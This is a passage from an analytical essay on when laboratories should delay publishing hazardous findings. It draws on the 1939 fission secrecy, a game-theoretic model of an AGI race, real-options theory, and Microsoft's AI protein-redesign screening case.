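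Such deference could also suppress findings that ought to be public. Bostrom and colleagues raise the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, cites this concession against them. They suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They also suggest that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse partly corrected this bias. They suspect that the bias is weak or absent in modern science, which rewards originality and priority.

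That reply is less convincing when companies hold the finding. A developer may want to hide a flaw in its own model whether or not secrecy makes anyone safer, so a vote among developers would be biased toward secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to people who could not publish the finding themselves but would bear the consequences. For the search procedure, these might include safety researchers outside the companies and representatives of users, though each extra voter could leak it.

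### Nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If splitting released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow and make a bomb possible. Szilard wanted to keep any such result from Germany. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, at first dismissed the idea with "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die.

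On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, suggesting that physicists might need to stop publishing on fission and promising to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission, but said nothing about secrecy (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). When no cable came for weeks, Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the plan. In March it reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

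The Columbia physicists had made the same discovery. They had sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publication, and Fermi had agreed to the delay because the majority wanted it. After the French note appeared, he saw no point in continuing it. Szilard disagreed because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released by each fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

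Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider agreement. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish priority, but the journals would delay printing them until the authors were certain that no harm would follow. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

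Joliot's group refused. Weart lists several reasons, including Joliot's belief in open science and a fear that others would publish first, which might have cost the group its funding for work on nuclear power. The group also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees at the edge of the Columbia group, or that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany. Columbia then published too. Szilard recalled that the head of department decided to publish partly because Rabi had heard that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that they had spread. But Szilard had told that physicist himself, under a promise of secrecy.

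By spring 1940, with Europe at war, American physicists had begun withholding important results. These included Fermi and Herbert Anderson's discovery that carbon could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor, and Louis Turner's idea that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for bombs. Turner had asked Szilard whether he should hold his paper back. German researchers gave up on graphite, a form of carbon, after their own measurement, and seeing the American result might have changed their minds.

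The French publication ended the option to delay for others. The case also shows how mistaken beliefs about rivals can cause preemption. Weart notes that the French and Fermi both believed scientists everywhere were working on the question, when only their two groups were doing experiments of this kind. Each might have waited longer if it had known this. But later findings were separate secrets, which their holders could still keep after the French published.

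We cannot tell from this case how much the delay would have achieved in 1939, because fission was already public and German physicists might soon have found the neutrons it releases. The case is also not a good test of waiting in order to learn more. Szilard mainly wanted to keep the information from an enemy, and the physicists who later kept quiet were helping their own side build the bomb. The physicists also had a common wartime enemy and a reason to trust one another, which competing AI laboratories may not have.

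### When everyone bears the harm

A race can continue even if every competitor thinks it may end in disaster. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models two countries that compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The winner takes a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both countries suffer a loss D. Deployment costs I. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

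Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected disaster appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect a country's choice between leading and following. Suppose V is 100, π is 0.5, D is 200 and I is 10. Leading is worth −60 and following is worth −100, so a country that expects its rival to deploy will try to deploy first. If D were 2,000, leading would still be better by 40. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which countries race despite an expected loss.

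Tan finds that waiting regains its value if the leader has to bear enough of the harm itself, for example through legal liability or money set aside in advance. In the example, an extra private loss of more than 80 after a disaster would make following better than leading. Sharing the prize also works, because neither country would gain by hurrying if each got half no matter which deployed first.

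Tan's comparison assumes that someone will deploy. If both countries held back, each would get 0, which is better than −60. As long as the payoffs stayed the same, a country that trusted its rival to wait would not want to deploy, so the race depends on mistrust as well as on the shared disaster. Holding back together resembles joint waiting in Weeds's model. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could let a leading country slow down, but warns that a country might rush out an unsafe system if it saw its rival about to deploy.

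The same cancellation applies to findings. If a rival will certainly publish the search procedure next week, most of the harm from it will happen anyway, and even modest credit can decide whether a laboratory publishes today. But in Tan's model a country that deploys AGI keeps the prize, whereas publishing a finding makes it available to competitors. A company that wants a lasting lead from a cheaper training method will therefore use it in secret. The race encourages companies to withhold such findings from the public but not to refrain from using them, so the acceleration hazard may remain.

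Liability is also harder to apply to a paper. Courts would struggle to trace a fraud back to one published method, and authors who paid for the harm but received little of the benefit would withhold too much. Sharing the credit is more practical. Szilard's plan for dated manuscripts would have done this, and published hashes could do it now. According to Lab Manager's *How to Foster Innovation in Science*, the publishers PLOS and eLife already offer "scoop protection" to researchers whose rivals publish first. If journals and employers gave equal credit to every group that could prove it held a finding, a team would lose less by finishing its tests. It could still lose all the benefit of waiting if another holder published first because they did not want credit and honestly believed that the world needed the paper now.

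## When to stop waiting

An argument for waiting goes too far if it rules out all publication, and it leads to the paralysis Crootof warned about. The argument can seem to do this when a laboratory has no rivals and no leaks, and so could keep a finding to itself indefinitely. Publication will be just as irreversible next year, and there will always be more to learn.

Progress in testing makes the objection harder to dismiss. Tewari describes an "AI waiting paradox" in which faster expected progress makes AI more attractive to firms but can also give them more reason to delay a full commitment. Similarly, a laboratory that expects safety tests to improve every year can always hope for a more reliable answer later.

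Waiting longer is worthwhile only if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected benefit it loses. The laboratory has to compare publishing now with waiting for particular evidence, and repeat the comparison each time evidence arrives. The case for waiting weakens as less remains worth learning, even though publication is still irreversible.

### After the test

In the running example, publishing a benign finding is worth 10 now and 8 after one period. Suppose that value falls by another 2 with each further period, while the harm from publishing a dangerous finding stays at 30. These figures are again illustrative.

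If a perfect test shows that the finding is benign, publishing at once is worth 8 and waiting another period is worth 6. Waiting no longer has an advantage because the laboratory has nothing left to learn. If the test shows that the finding is dangerous, more waiting is equally pointless. The laboratory should then decide not to publish, and describe this as a decision rather than a delay.

An imperfect test leaves some doubt, so the laboratory might want a second one. Suppose it has used the test that catches 80% of dangerous findings and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones. It could now spend another period on a second test with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first, or on a perfect test if one exists:

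| First result | Chance of danger | Publish now | Wait for a similar test | Wait for a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 5% | 6.0 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Alarm | 67% | −17.3 | 0 | 2.0 |

If a finding passes the first test, the laboratory should publish it, even though a second test would provide more information. If the first test raises an alarm, a similar second test is useless, because the finding would still be too risky to publish even if it passed. Only a much better test would give the laboratory a reason to delay its decision further.

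Once the chance of danger is low enough, even a perfect test does not justify further delay. If p is the remaining chance of danger, a perfect test would avoid an average harm of 30p, and the delay would lose an average benefit of 2 × (1 − p). The loss is larger once p falls below 2/32, or about 6%, and the laboratory should then publish, however much it could still learn.

This limit depends on how quickly the finding loses value. If a benign finding lost only 0.1 per period, the limit would be about 0.3%, and a long series of tests might be worthwhile. The argument can therefore support long delays for findings that lose value slowly, but only while more useful evidence is expected.

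A laboratory also has to look ahead to when the evidence will arrive. Suppose a perfect test takes three periods and reveals nothing until the end. A laboratory that considered only the next period would expect no evidence and publish for a value of 2, but waiting all three periods is worth 0.8 × 4, or 3.2.

### When the answer is always about to arrive

Reviewing the decision regularly doesn't guarantee that a delay will end, because tests overrun. Suppose the laboratory's perfect test might not finish in the coming period, and the team is willing to wait just one more period. At the start, waiting is better than publishing if the test has at least a 27% chance of finishing. If it doesn't finish, publishing without an answer is worth 0.4, and an 8% chance is enough to justify waiting another period. After a second missed date, publishing without an answer is worth −1.2, which is worse than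 never publishing, so any chance of finishing justifies waiting again.

Each missed date makes publishing without an answer harder to justify, because the finding's benefit has shrunk while its possible harm has not. A team could calculate correctly at every review and still hold the finding until it was worthless. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes a related process in firms as "rational escalation". Money already spent no longer counts in the decision, so a project that was a mistake to start can be worth continuing.

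A laboratory can avoid some repeated delays by treating a missed date as evidence about the test. If a team expected an answer in March and then in June, it should have less confidence in a September date. It should also decide at the start, while publishing without an answer is still a reasonable alternative, how many extensions it would accept.

### Options without an exercise date

Management researchers met a similar problem when firms began to describe exploratory projects as options, in which a small first investment buys the right to invest more if the news is good. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, object that many of these projects are open-ended commitments, because nobody has set the conditions for dropping them. Unlike an option on a share, a research project usually has no expiry date or market price. If a firm values a project on the assumption that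 it will stop after bad news, and then doesn't stop, the valuation is misleading.

Stopping is difficult partly because of what Adner and Levinthal call the "impossibility of proving failure". A technology that misses its target might still succeed with more time or money, a different method or other customers. Withheld findings present the reverse difficulty, since no number of failed attacks can prove that every attack will fail. A team can therefore publish only if it accepts weaker evidence of safety than proof, such as a set number of failed attempts by skilled testers.

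Incentives make it even harder to stop. An executive who oversees many projects can drop one without much consequence, but the career of the manager who runs it may suffer. Managers at one technology company told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the company had formally recognised it should end but repeatedly put off ending.

Under this criticism, withholding a finding counts as a delay only if someone will later consider publishing it. An institution that withholds a finding without scheduling a review is still free to publish it, but that freedom is worthless if nobody will ever consider doing so. In the running example, the institution then gets the 0 from never publishing instead of the 6.4 from waiting for a perfect test, and it gives up the 2 it could have had by publishing at once.

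Adner and Levinthal expect firms that really manage projects as options to use strict mandates, milestones and formal decisions about whether to continue. They acknowledge that such rules may lead a firm to end a project just as it turns up something unexpected and useful. *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), a reply in the same journal, argues that good timing requires flexibility when returns are volatile. It also argues that firms mostly avoid escalating commitment to failing projects, and that the problem arises mainly outside unregulated for-profit organisations. This offers little reassurance about universities and public institutes, which also hold dangerous findings.

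Adner and Levinthal (2004) reply in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that their critics treat the difficulty as a matter of implementation and overlook what a firm gives up to make projects easy to end. A laboratory faces a milder form of this trade-off. A rigid deadline might force a decision a week before a decisive result, but unlimited extensions would make the deadline meaningless. The laboratory can allow an extension only if someone names the result it is waiting for and sets a new date.

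### Blame for publishing and blame for silence

Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are, even when a change would be better. A finding stays unpublished unless somebody acts, so this bias favours leaving it unpublished.

Blame is likely to have the same effect. If criminals use the search procedure to commit fraud, investigators may trace the method to the paper, and journalists can name the authors. But if a fraud succeeds because developers never heard about a weak spot, the victims are unlikely to learn that a warning existed, and the people who delayed the warning may not know about the fraud.

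Even a moderate imbalance can change the decision. Suppose the finding has passed its first test, leaving a 5% chance of danger, and the person in charge counts any harm from publishing double because they would be blamed for it. The chance of danger below which no further test is worthwhile then falls from about 6% to about 3%, so this person would wait for a perfect test when an impartial person would publish. Someone who expected no blame for silence, and therefore ignored the benefit lost by waiting, would wait as long as any danger remained. The endless delay in the original objection comes from ignoring this lost benefit.

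Authors who want credit often have an incentive to publish early, which makes them poor judges of their own findings, but an official who answers only for harmful publications is no better. Government secrecy raises the same question of who should decide. An annotated bibliography from InterPARES Trust (2017) summarises a proposal to let an appeals panel and courts that hear freedom of information cases declassify a document, as well as its creator.

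### What a justified delay requires

These difficulties suggest five things that a laboratory should write down before it delays a finding:

1. The uncertainty it wants to resolve. "Can attackers use this procedure through a chat window?" is specific enough to test, while "we need to understand the risks better" could justify a delay of any length.
2. The source of the evidence. For the search procedure, this would be a team of testers with only an attacker's access, a budget and a starting date.
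3. The result that would lead to publication. The laboratory might agree to publish if skilled testers fail for a stated number of hours. If it can't think of any result that would persuade it to publish, it has already decided.
4. A review date, set by when the evidence is due.
5. Someone other than the author to make the decision, who will answer for the harm from silence as well as the harm from publishing.

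The review should end in a written decision to publish or keep waiting, so that reviewers have to justify further delay too. Publishing automatically on the review date would be a stronger safeguard against indefinite delay, but if the meeting were cancelled, a finding that had failed the test for publication could be released anyway.

A laboratory waiting for defences needs to change only the first three items. It should name the repair, who is making it, and how widely they must distribute it before the laboratory publishes.

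A delay that meets all five requirements can still be a mistake, but the requirements make the calculation possible. Unless the test is named, for example, nobody can estimate how likely it is to catch a dangerous finding. The requirements also help outsiders distinguish a real delay from a pretext.

### Microsoft's protein-screening project

Companies that make DNA to order use safety software to screen customers' requests. In autumn 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that this software missed them. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz dates the first technical report to 27 October 2023. A US government biosecurity official who read the work at the workshop advised against distributing it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*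 (2025).

Microsoft then worked confidentially for ten months with DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and biosecurity specialists. Horvitz (2025) says in *When AI Meets Biology* that the team took its method from how computer security specialists handle new flaws. In a podcast by Microsoft Research (2025), Wittmann recalled that the major screening systems had a first patch within a week or two. But that patch came from work on a single toxin. To find out whether it would work for others, the team tested the software on more than 76,000 redesigned variants of 72 proteins, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity*.

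Around July 2024, the team told an international consortium of DNA suppliers about the flaw and the patches. In December it released a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024), which reported that the patched programs detected an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work like the original proteins. The team estimated that likelihood by computer and produced none of the proteins.

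The final paper took much longer. The team asked government agencies and outside experts what it should publish, and got contradictory advice. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, nearly two years after the discovery. Co-author Tessa Alexanian said in the podcast that the paper restored much of the information missing from the preprint.

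The most sensitive data and code are still not public. The team sorted them into three tiers by how much they might help someone do harm. Researchers apply for access to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, giving their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can reply. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently, and the arrangement allows declassification "when risks subside", in Horvitz's words.

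#### How the delay compares with the requirements

The ten months of confidential work largely meet the first three requirements. The team wanted to know whether patched software could catch redesigned proteins in general, it had a way to test this, and it planned to disclose the flaw once the patches were in wide use. The delay mainly gave time to put real defences in place. The published accounts describe a condition for disclosure but no review date. That omission matters less when the work produces regular results and ends in under a year.

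The fifteen months between telling the industry and publishing in *Science* are harder to justify. By then, suppliers had the patches. The team was still unsure how much the details would help an attacker and was relying mostly on conflicting expert opinion. More months of consultation were unlikely to settle that disagreement. The preprint limited the loss by making the main result public after about five months. The team also spent some of the time designing the access system, which other researchers can now copy. Alexanian said, "Let's do it faster next time," and Wittmann hoped that later teams would not need a year and a half for the same decisions.

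The continued restriction of the data has the weakness Adner and Levinthal described. Horvitz's account of declassification gives neither a release date nor the evidence that would show the risks have subsided. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) later concluded from their own tests and from laboratory work with harmless proteins that patched software is effective against widely used design tools. Yet they restricted access to that study's supplementary data through the IBBIS system too. They may have been right, since they expect design tools to improve and current screening to become less effective. But if reassuring results don't lead to release because later results may be worse, it is unclear what evidence would.

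A fixed schedule could help in deciding when to stop waiting. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, a coauthor of the study, would like someone to repeat it every six months because the design tools keep changing. Each repetition could include a review of what to release.

The team also only partly met the requirement for an independent decision. The editors and reviewers at *Science* pressed for more detail than the authors wanted to give, and IBBIS now controls access instead of Microsoft. However, Alexanian is both an author of the paper and the technical lead of IBBIS, and Microsoft paid for the system. Tiered access reduces the harm of continued secrecy, because researchers with a good reason can still get the data.

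#### What nobody can know about the delay

No one can observe what would have happened if Microsoft had published in November 2023. Attackers might have used the flaw before suppliers could patch it, or nobody might have tried. Diggans told Michigan Public (*AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, 2025) that Twist had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. He thought the number of people attempting misuse "may be very close to zero". If he is right, the delay may have prevented very little. But a single success could do enormous harm, so a short record without one does not show that the danger was small.

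The team also made its main decisions without knowing how severe the flaw was. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* notes that this remained unclear without laboratory tests of the redesigned proteins. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told Michigan Public that testing the dangerous ones might conflict with treaties against biological weapons. The follow-up study therefore tested safe proteins instead, which gives indirect evidence about the toxic ones.

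Other people could have found the same flaw in secret, because the design tools were free to download. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) recounts that the team was willing to include anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours, reasoning that such a person was already close to the discovery. If rediscovery was that easy for experts, confidentiality mainly protected the public from less skilled people.

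The patches also have limits that publishing earlier or later would not have changed. Screening is voluntary, so they help only when an order goes to a company that screens. The computational biologist Alfonso Valencia said in *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025) that the improvements worked in the cases tested but did not solve the general problem. He saw the decision to withhold the software as further evidence that such defences are weak.

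The case for the ten-month delay therefore has to rest on what the team knew in 2023. It knew of a flaw of unknown severity, had a repair that suppliers could distribute, and reasonably expected to finish within months. The lack of known attacks since then adds little support, because there would be no known attacks whether the delay had prevented one or nobody had planned one.
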